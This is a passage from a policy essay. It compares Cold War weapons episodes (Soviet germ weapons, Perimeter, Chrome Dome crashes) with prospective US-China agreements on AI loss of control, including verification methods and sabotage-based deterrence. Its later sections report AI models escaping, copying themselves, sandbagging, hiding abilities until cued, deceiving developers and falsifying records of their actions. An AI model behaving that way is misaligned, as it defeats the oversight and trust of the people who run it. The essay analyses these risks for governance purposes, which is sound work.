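On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because officials judged that the weapons were not militarily useful. On 10 April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning them. Raymond Zilinskas (2016) finds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders had already decided, at some point between 1969 and 1971, to develop such weapons. The Soviet documents are still classified. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg relied mainly on scientists from the programme's civilian side, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decision.

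The Soviet germ weapons programme dated from 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. A faction in the Defence Ministry saw no need for it, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, where genetic engineering was just beginning, and he needed money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists told the two historians that he was not personally interested in germ weapons. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry.

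Distrust of the United States helped win over doubters. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew this was false.

The Americans had encouraged this suspicion. In slides for the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg describes a covert operation to mislead Moscow about American work on germ weapons. After Nixon announced that the United States was giving up these weapons, the operation spread the story that a secret offensive programme continued. It ended in mid-1971, after somebody at a briefing alerted the White House staff. Leitenberg found no trace of the operation in the available Soviet documents, so it may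 have had no effect.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran about 45 facilities. One of them, the Vector institute in Siberia, had a staff of 4,200, of whom 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Scientists developed antibiotic-resistant plague and tried to combine viruses. President Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in April 1992.

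Nobody outside the Russian military knows what the weapons were for. Some of the scientists guessed that the army would have used them on the survivors of a nuclear war in North America, and many others named China as the target. Leitenberg suspects that the programme may simply have run out of control, producing weapons that the army had no good means of delivering. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone.

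### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership had a better reason for building Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a nuclear counterattack that went into service in 1985. According to Nicholas Thompson (2009) in *Wired*, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected explosions and the lines to the military command went dead, the authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

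After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A false alarm from a faulty radar or a flock of geese might have pushed a leader into launching first. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether anything exploded, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that this was "why we have the system".

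Yarynich was defending his own work, but his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. Perimeter lowered the risk that a frightened leader would launch by mistake, but it created a smaller risk that a few officers, cut off from everyone else, would launch because of false sensor readings and a broken telephone line. The United States had made a similar choice with less machinery. Bruce Blair (1993), a specialist on nuclear command, wrote that American commanders had long had the authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

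In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that the United States had told the Soviet Union about its airborne bombers to deter an attack, while the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, former CIA director James Woolsey was astonished when Thompson described the system to him, and replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

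### Hydrogen bombs in the air

From November 1961, the US Air Force kept about a dozen B-52 bombers armed with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock in an operation called Chrome Dome. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, designed it so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. According to Nukestrat, a website about nuclear forces, each bomber carried either four hydrogen bombs or two larger ones, so between 24 and 48 bombs were in the air at any time.

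On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the fields, and the US Navy took almost three months to find another bomb in the sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that more than 1,600 Air Force staff worked on the clean-up.

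The flights continued. Senior Pentagon officials had been trying to end them for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that missiles and new warning radars had made them unnecessary. The military chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland, then a Danish territory. Six of the crew ejected safely and a seventh died, according to the Black Vault, an archive of government records. The bomber crashed onto the sea ice, where the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and spread radioactive material. Strategic Air Command took nuclear weapons off its alert flights almost immediately.

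The crash could have been far worse. Some of the bombers flew near Thule to watch the American early-warning radar there, so that if contact with the radar was lost, commanders could find out whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that a nuclear explosion in the crash might have destroyed both the bomber and the radar, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

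The flights continued after the Palomares crash but ended after Thule. In a 1981 list of nuclear accidents, the US Department of Defense attributed their end to the two crashes, the rising cost of the flights, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The missiles mattered because they did the bombers' most urgent job at less risk. The Air Force also kept some bombers armed and ready on the ground. According to the same list, no American accident had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, which is a credit to the bombs' designers. But the designs had many chances to fail, since Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 Air Force accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968.

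### When rivals shared safety technology

Governments have sometimes helped rivals avoid accidents. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared technology that prevents accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a weapon.

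In the early 1960s American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962 so that Moscow would hear about them. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together on securing Russian warheads, but Washington refused a request from Chinese weapons scientists for help with locks. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons but held back advanced American locks.

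Ding explains the pattern partly by the technology. The early locks were simple enough to share by describing the idea. Later ones were built into the warhead, so sharing them required experts to work closely together and risk revealing how the weapons were designed. That required trust, which American scientists developed with their Russian counterparts but not with the Chinese.

This distinction is useful for AI. A rival needs no help to follow the advice to test a self-copying model on a sealed network. Detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities takes skill and access to the model, and people who teach the method may also reveal how their own models work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear locks to suggest that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical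 matters. Sheehan is willing to share more, provided that a method adds much more to safety than to capability.

Ding's cases show that states can help rivals with safety, but the helpers gave up little by providing it. Putting a lock on a Soviet warhead did not make it more dangerous to Americans. Cooperation also may not last. NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, reports that competition has derailed official talks on nuclear security between the United States and China. In July 2026, the joint training centre that the two countries opened outside Beijing in 2016 hosted a meeting of experts instead of official talks.

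### The case for accepting the risk today

People who want the United States to race for advanced AI often agree that the technology is dangerous, but they think losing the race would be more dangerous. The American AI Action Plan, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A congressional commission on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence.

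Supporters of racing see a lead as a safety measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could give up some of its lead to make its systems safe, while a country in a close contest could not. Supporters also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, so a pause would delay this work too. They expect China to keep going regardless of what the United States does, and think American restraint would give China an advantage that it might never lose.

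The germ-weapons case supports them on one point. Nixon gave up the weapons without waiting for Moscow, which secretly built more. But the United States lost little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet programme never produced a clear military advantage. A state would probably lose as little by giving up escaped or disloyal AI systems, but it might lose more by delaying its most capable models.

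Airborne alert is evidence against the idea that a lead makes a country careful. When Strategic Air Command started its Chrome Dome airborne alert in November 1961, American officials already knew how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The command's leaders still feared a surprise attack on their bombers, despite the missile lead. A government that is ahead in AI could likewise find a reason to keep hurrying.

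Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a lead helps safety only if the leader is able to stop. A leader that discovers its next system is unsafe but feels it cannot wait gains little from the discovery. They add that racing leaves less time for research. If racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it. Laws, treaties and public institutions are hard to speed up at all.

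They doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else because it would need such a large lead. One country might dominate another whose AI was many generations older, but not one whose AI was only slightly worse. Getting that far ahead is difficult, partly because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. A race could also make nuclear war more likely. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to find, each side would fear losing its weapons in a first strike and might put them on higher alert. Short warning times led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and AI could shorten them again.

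These replies work best against racing for its own sake. They are weaker against an official convinced that the rival is racing, because holding back would then lose the lead without removing the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint by one country to encourage restraint in the other, but Nixon's renunciation had no such effect on Moscow.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management. His position implies that each country can manage the danger by itself, but an escaped system might not stay in the country that built it.

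Some people in China suspect that safety talks are meant to contain their country. American chip restrictions give them some reason to think so, and a rule that froze development would also keep China in second place. The Soviet Union had a similar objection in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy.

The suspicion doesn't fit every proposal, though. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules, which he would have had little reason to do if his government saw them mainly as a way to hold China back. President Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, and had asked in Shanghai in July for shared rules and technical standards. A ban on letting AI systems escape would leave China free to catch up, but a cap on computing power might not, so Chinese officials can reasonably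 welcome the ban and distrust the cap.

### What separated the cases

Leaders took a danger more seriously when it came close to them, but often moved it elsewhere instead of ending it. In 1937 a Soviet scientist who had caught plague in a laboratory travelled to Moscow and died there, as did two people he had infected. The Kremlin then moved his institute to an island in a lake. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities closed the production line there and moved its work to Kazakhstan. Nearly everyone in the Soviet Union was vaccinated against smallpox, so leaders may have expected a smallpox weapon to harm mainly other people.

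Moving the work to a remote site would offer less protection against a self-replicating AI system than against germs. A sealed network is the closest equivalent to an island, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. This should make leaders more cautious about AI than they were about germs, if they believe a system could escape and do serious harm at home.

Accidents changed policy only under some conditions. The Sverdlovsk accident changed little, because the Soviet government for years falsely blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The crashes at Palomares and Thule left wreckage on the territory of American allies, where Washington could not hide it, although it did mislead people about the details. The official story was that the bomber at Thule had not been on a routine flight there. Nukestrat calls this a lie, because American planes had kept nuclear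 bombs over Greenland continuously for almost a decade.

A public accident alone did not end the Air Force's flights. The Air Force cut them back after the first crash, at Palomares, and gave them up after the second, when missiles had made them easier to do without. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack looks more like the response to Palomares. The company paused some training and added safeguards, but neither it nor its rivals have a substitute that would let them stop building more capable models.

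Secrecy did the most to keep dangerous programmes going, because it prevented officials who might have objected from doing so. Pentagon civilians knew about the bomber flights and could argue against them, even if they took years to win. University of Maryland slides list only four people who knew everything about the Soviet germ-weapons programme in 1990, and the foreign minister was not among them. When Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to American and British accusations that year, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

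By November 1986 the Politburo under Mikhail Gorbachev was discussing how to destroy its biological weapons, because it was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons and expected foreign inspectors to visit Soviet sites. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk had not led it to consider this. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained delays, and advanced research continued.

AI companies would struggle to keep a serious accident secret for long because they have many employees, customers and outside investigators. Even so, OpenAI kept some incidents quiet for months. A defence ministry that lost control of an AI system on its own closed network could hide the accident much more easily, and colleagues who would have wanted to stop the project might never hear of it.

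## Could each side tell whether the other was keeping the agreement?

Each side could check only some of the other's precautions. If both governments consented, inspectors could start visiting known data centres almost at once and see whether a laboratory kept its models on sealed machines. Nobody can yet prove to a rival that a model does not mislead its own developers, or that no dangerous system is running in secret.

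Verification matters even for a pact that serves both sides, because in an assurance game each state holds back only if it expects the other to. It doesn't have to be perfect, but the less a government fears losing control of AI, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back, and the more verification it will want.

### What a captain sees

A captain can see another navy break an agreement by crowding his ship, but a government looking at a rival's data centre sees a large building and its power supply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) found that satellites and spies can show the broad scale of a rival's computing, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. Satellite images cannot distinguish a laboratory that supervises its AI agents closely from one that leaves them alone.

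To be confident that the other side was keeping the agreement, a rival would have to believe two claims, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sets out for a related problem. The first is that the AI systems the rival knows about lack the forbidden ability or tendency. The second is that there are no highly capable systems it doesn't know about.

Small projects are the hardest to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates, from a single analysis, that outsiders could detect a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It acknowledges that researchers have done little work on owners who try to hide such a site. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that about half the technical innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100s, and considers clusters that small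 effectively undetectable.

Some of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests run on consumer hardware, so a secret replication project could fit in one room. Aarne and Petrie accept that any system of checks would miss small amounts of computing, but they expect the most powerful models, which need far more chips, to pose most of the danger. If they are right, the checks below could cover the systems that matter most for loss of control.

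| Method | What it could show about replication | What it could show about deception | Secrets at risk | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safeguards | Whether a rule exists | Whether a rule exists | Few | Yes |
| Exchanged test results | Whether the developer's own test found the ability | Only deception that the test brings out | How capable the model is | Yes, on trust |
| Joint tests | Whether a model the rival can examine has the ability | Only deception that the test brings out | The model's abilities and the test questions | Yes, for models with public weights |
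| Data centre inspections | Whether the machines holding a model are sealed off | Almost nothing | Size, layout and equipment | Yes, with consent |
| Records of computation | Which declared models ran, and where | Whether the developer ran its tests and monitoring | Code and training methods | Not reliably |
| Hardware checks | Whether weights stayed on approved chips | How much supervision a model received | Few, if the design works | No |
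| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden projects and ignored safeguards | Deception that staff noticed | Whatever the source passes on | Yes |
| Incident reports | Escapes and attempted escapes | Deception discovered afterwards | Weak points and abilities | Only just beginning |

### Documents and tests

The two governments could exchange documents straight away. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators already require developers to register and test their models, though the early rules mainly concerned the information AI spreads online. American developers have promised the White House that they will set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Such documents show that a rule exists, but not that anyone follows it, and Beijing might not trust an auditor hired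 by American companies.

A rival would learn more from test results. Each side could run the same replication test on its own models and exchange the scores, but each would have to trust the other to report them honestly. Testing each other's models would be more convincing. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs closed, so American officials can check more for themselves than Chinese officials can. Neither side can learn about a laboratory's unpublished models by testing its published ones.

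Testing a closed model is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the testers must know they have the right model, neither side must be able to steal from the other, and the test has to work. A "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a chip, could help with the first two. It runs only code that both sides approved and shows neither side the other's data. Nvidia's AI chips offer a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Even perfect security would not make the test a good one, and they judged the science of testing models to be at an early stage.

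A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep parts of their tests hidden. In a joint test, each side would then have to accept questions it had not seen.

### Inside the data centre

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. For a pact on replication, they would also want to know whether the machines holding a model could send its weights out.

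Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users in text but cannot join a training run spread over several sites. The same limit would slow a model's escape. For example, copying out 500 gigabytes of weights at one megabyte a second would take nearly six days. Inspectors could confirm the limit without reading any of the laboratory's code, which makes it one of the most practical checks on replication at a known site.

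To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need records of computation. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work without exposing a laboratory's secrets:

1. As each job runs, the equipment produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short code that fixes the data used without revealing them. The laboratory cannot later substitute different data without the codes failing to match.
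2. The laboratory sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the code, runs the agreed checks and reports only whether the job followed the rules.

A laboratory could use this method to prove that it had tested the model it actually released, but no neutral centre of this kind exists yet. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might be able to design and install devices on network cables within several months to produce the codes, whereas adding new features to AI chips would take years. In July 2025 they judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, written by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still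 described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. It could stop a model's weights from moving to unapproved chips, which would come close to enforcing a ban on replication. For other risks, they suggest requiring developers to use a set amount of computing to supervise each model in use. The processor could confirm that they had used that amount, but not that the supervision worked.

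Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips, so Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample. If a cheat has altered 1,000 chips and inspectors examine one chip in 1,000, the inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip. That might deter a government from secretly training a large model. But Aarne and Petrie note that one altered chip might be enough to get a model out, and inspectors would miss a single chip 99.9% of the time.

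Stricter checks would be very intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The treaty is meant to stop superintelligence, a much larger aim than preventing escapes. Laboratories would be wary of any inspector who could learn how their models work, given the accusations of AI theft between the US and China that Lim and Kok (2026) mention in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

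### Whistleblowers, spies and incident reports

Other checks need no new technology. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain AI research, many of which would also work for a ban on replication. Engineers would probably know if their laboratory had let an agent copy itself to outside machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying this scheme and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since someone who told foreign inspectors about a military project could face prison at home.

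Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's consent. Treaties from SALT I to New START, which limited American and Soviet or Russian nuclear weapons, let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with this monitoring. AI research is harder to monitor this way, because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation.

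Incident reports would show what had gone wrong despite the precautions. In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). But a lack of reports would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that nothing had happened, that the government was hiding something, or that nobody had noticed. Australia's security agencies, for example, missed an intrusion into a government portal until OpenAI reported it.

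A rival might also disbelieve an honest report. Aarne and Petrie note that if one government warned that a model had cheated on its safety tests, the other might suspect a trick to make it too cautious. They suggest supporting such warnings with verifiable records of what the model did. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue that includes consultation and a review after an incident, when officials could ask for such evidence.

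### When a government does not know it is in breach

Unlike a captain who aims his guns at another ship, a government whose laboratory runs a deceptive model may not know that it has broken the rules, because the model misleads the people who would report the breach. The government could declare in good faith, but wrongly, that it was complying.

Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose one model in ten misleads its developers, every honest model passes the test, and the test catches 80% of the deceptive ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being deceptive, down from 10%. But if deceptive models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%. Nobody knows which catch rate is closer to the truth, because when a deceptive model passes, developers count it as honest.

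In laboratory tests, models have already hidden abilities and misbehaved only when a prompt contained a specific cue. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", among the open problems in testing.

If researchers could read a model's intentions from its inner workings, they would not have to rely on its behaviour. Aarne and Petrie hope for an automated lie detector that shows when a model believes a statement is false. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are much less hopeful. They write that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and that current models lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.

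Governments could verify a rule about developers' conduct more easily than a ban on deceptive models. For example, a pact could require laboratories to keep records of their agents' actions that the agents cannot alter, and to compare them with the agents' own reports. This would address a known problem, since OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions in July 2026. Inspectors could confirm that the recording system was running. The records would reveal lies about what an agent had done, but not an ability that a model was hiding and had never used.

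The replication rule has the same problem, because a model might hide its ability to copy itself. Limits on what can leave a data centre are more dependable than tests here, since they work even if the model hides that ability.

An honest mistake could also damage relations. If Chinese researchers discovered that an American model had been deceiving its developers, Washington might truthfully reply that it had not known, but Beijing would struggle to tell whether that was true.

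### What a state can do alone

A government that cannot prove it is complying can still try to make its promise believable. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their methods come from research on how states make credible promises, and most could also apply to red lines.

The simplest method is a public promise, which a government would damage its reputation by breaking. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a country about to gain overwhelming power. A country would usually gain much less from running an uncontrolled system, so concern for its reputation should restrain it more. But a secret breach would not damage its reputation until someone discovered it.

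A government could also make a visible sacrifice, such as keeping a finished model offline for months while engineers improve its safeguards. Patell and Guest think such "sunk costs" would fail in the case they study, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one does and would willingly make the same sacrifice.

The worked game gives a more encouraging result. If its partner trusts it, an honest state that puts the risk at 20% scores 0 instead of −32.4, a gain of 32.4. A state that puts the risk at 5% and intends to cheat scores +5 instead of −8.8, a gain of 13.8. Sacrificing 20 points to earn that trust would therefore be worthwhile only for the honest state. The gap between the two gains narrows as the lead becomes more valuable. If being ahead were worth 20 instead of 10, the cheat would gain about 23 from being trusted.

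Patell and Guest also discuss giving the US Congress more information about the Pentagon's most secret programmes. This would suit red lines well, because the Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme even from senior officials. If more people knew about a military AI project, more could object to it. Developers could also write a ban on self-copying into the published rules for their models' behaviour, though training does not always make models follow such rules.

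A more speculative idea is for a state to place valuable assets in a third country, which would return them only if the state kept its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the owner could keep using remotely. They admit that setting the right amount would be hard, and that a powerful enough state might take the chips back.

The strongest method would make the forbidden act impossible, for example by keeping all capable models on hardware that their weights could not leave. But the rival would still have to confirm that the hardware worked and that no capable models existed elsewhere. None of these steps binds the next government, which may have different aims.

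### How much checking would be enough?

Some safety agreements have worked with very little checking. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement has no inspections, and the 1972 naval agreement relied on what crews saw. Harack and colleagues note that confidence-building measures are not meant to be verified. Sheehan would rely on talks, where each side can learn how well the other understands the risks, and considers this useful evidence of what the other might do.

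Light checking is easiest to justify where cheating would bring little gain. Hardly any state wants a system that escapes its own control, so a government might accept written safeguards, occasional visits and incident reports as enough. George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, defended a 1987 missile treaty as verifiable enough, though he said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

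In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues the opposite, using a model in which two countries pause development of their most capable AI. Each could secretly resume, so each must be able to catch the other in time to respond. The pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating.

The monitoring becomes more expensive over time. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six months, so the leader would have to detect cheating sooner. The pact stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting.

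These figures come from an invented scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also leaves out the harm to a country's security if a rival learns its secrets, so monitoring could have greater drawbacks than the example assumes.

Gan's pact would stop both countries from doing something they badly want to do, while a rule against letting systems escape would not. The Beijing wording is closer to Gan's pact because it would cover many of the most useful agents. A government that accepted it would give up a lot and would want strong evidence that its rival had done the same. A pact that let both sides run such agents on sealed machines would give them less reason to cheat, and inspectors could check the machines without proving anything about the agents.

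## Does a safety agreement need a threat behind it?

An agreement on loss of control probably needs some threat behind it, because a government that thought the danger was small would otherwise have little reason to comply. The threat should apply to governments that refuse the agreed safeguards or hide an AI's escape. If it applied to the escape itself, governments would learn to hide accidents.

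Some strategists favour a much larger threat, in which rival powers stand ready to wreck each other's most dangerous AI projects.

### The case for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could destroy the other in return. They argue in five steps:

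1. A state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. Failure would threaten them too. If the leading state lost control of its system, the damage could reach everyone.
4. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail, and they have the means. Spies can get into laboratories, hackers can disrupt training, and missiles can destroy a data centre.
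5. Each government knows this, so it avoids projects that would provoke an attack and expects its rival to do the same.

Any government may act if it judges a rival's project to be an unacceptable risk. The clearest case is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors. The Beijing red line on replication overlaps with this case because it also covers self-improvement.

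In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the harm. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect governments to be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends, and want to make any sabotage more orderly. Governments would say in advance which steps they might take, from covert sabotage to open attack, and keep discussing what would provoke them. They would also accept inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that a rival might see as a bid for dominance.

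Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat as a route to an agreement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They also doubt that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason.

The worked game supports them up to a point. A state that put the risk of losing control at 5% scored +5 by crossing the line alone, so warnings about shared danger would not stop it. If crossing also brought a guaranteed penalty of more than 5, the state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. With a penalty above about 24, it would hold back even if its rival crossed. Any penalty between those values turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is the situation supporters of a safety pact believe governments are already in. A penalty of 5 is only half what the lead was worth to that state, so it could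 be much milder than an air strike.

### Fearon on bargaining and enforcement

Stein sorted agreements into those that need policing and those that hold without it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks this division is misleading, because most governments first have to choose among many possible versions of a deal, which they rank differently, and then have to keep each other to the one they chose.

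The political scientist James Fearon models this as a game with two phases. In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for the deal it prefers, and both are worse off without a deal until one gives in. In the enforcement phase, each can gain by cheating until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

A deal therefore survives only if each side can spot cheating soon enough. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.5 a year to each state, having no deal is worth −1 a year, and both discount the future by 10% a year. If a state that cheats gains 10 a year until the other side notices, Fearon's formula gives the other side about 18 months to notice. If the cheating state gains 50 a year, the limit is less than four months.

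Expectations about enforcement also affect how hard states bargain. If neither state thinks any version of the agreement would hold, neither has a reason to negotiate seriously, and they may settle for a vague declaration. If they expect a deal to last, they bargain harder, because whoever wins the better terms will enjoy them for longer. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that discount the future by 10% a year take a year on average to agree in the slowest outcome the model allows. At 5%, they take two years.

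His main historical case is the early Cold War. Moscow refused to admit inspectors, and Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese. While monitoring looked impossible, American officials used arms talks mostly for propaganda. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s and led to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests and respond with its own. Another obstacle was that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production, so he preferred to wait for better terms. An American official who expects the United States to win the AI race could reason the same way.

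Fearon's argument counts against the idea that a shared fear is enough. Two governments that feared an AI escape would still have to agree on a wording, and the Beijing version would burden Chinese companies that publish their models more than American ones. But it doesn't show that a pact needs a threat of attack, because the punishment in his model is that cooperation stops. He also accepts that a few agreements, such as air traffic rules, largely enforce themselves.

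### Objections to the sabotage plan

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them (an obvious red line, visible attacks, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules) and doubt it has the other three. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a government would struggle to say which step crossed the red line.

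Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves is a clear enough line. They also think vagueness can help. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. This example works because a government that attacks a power grid has usually chosen to. It is less reassuring when applied to AI agents, which might attack one without orders.

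David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence, objects that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster.

Rivals would also have to know how far a project had got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires visibility and the ability of each side to sabotage the other. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal admits. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause a war, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. This is a good answer to people who would rather race, but a weaker one to people who prefer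 a pact without sabotage, because such a pact doesn't require anyone to guess from outside when to attack.

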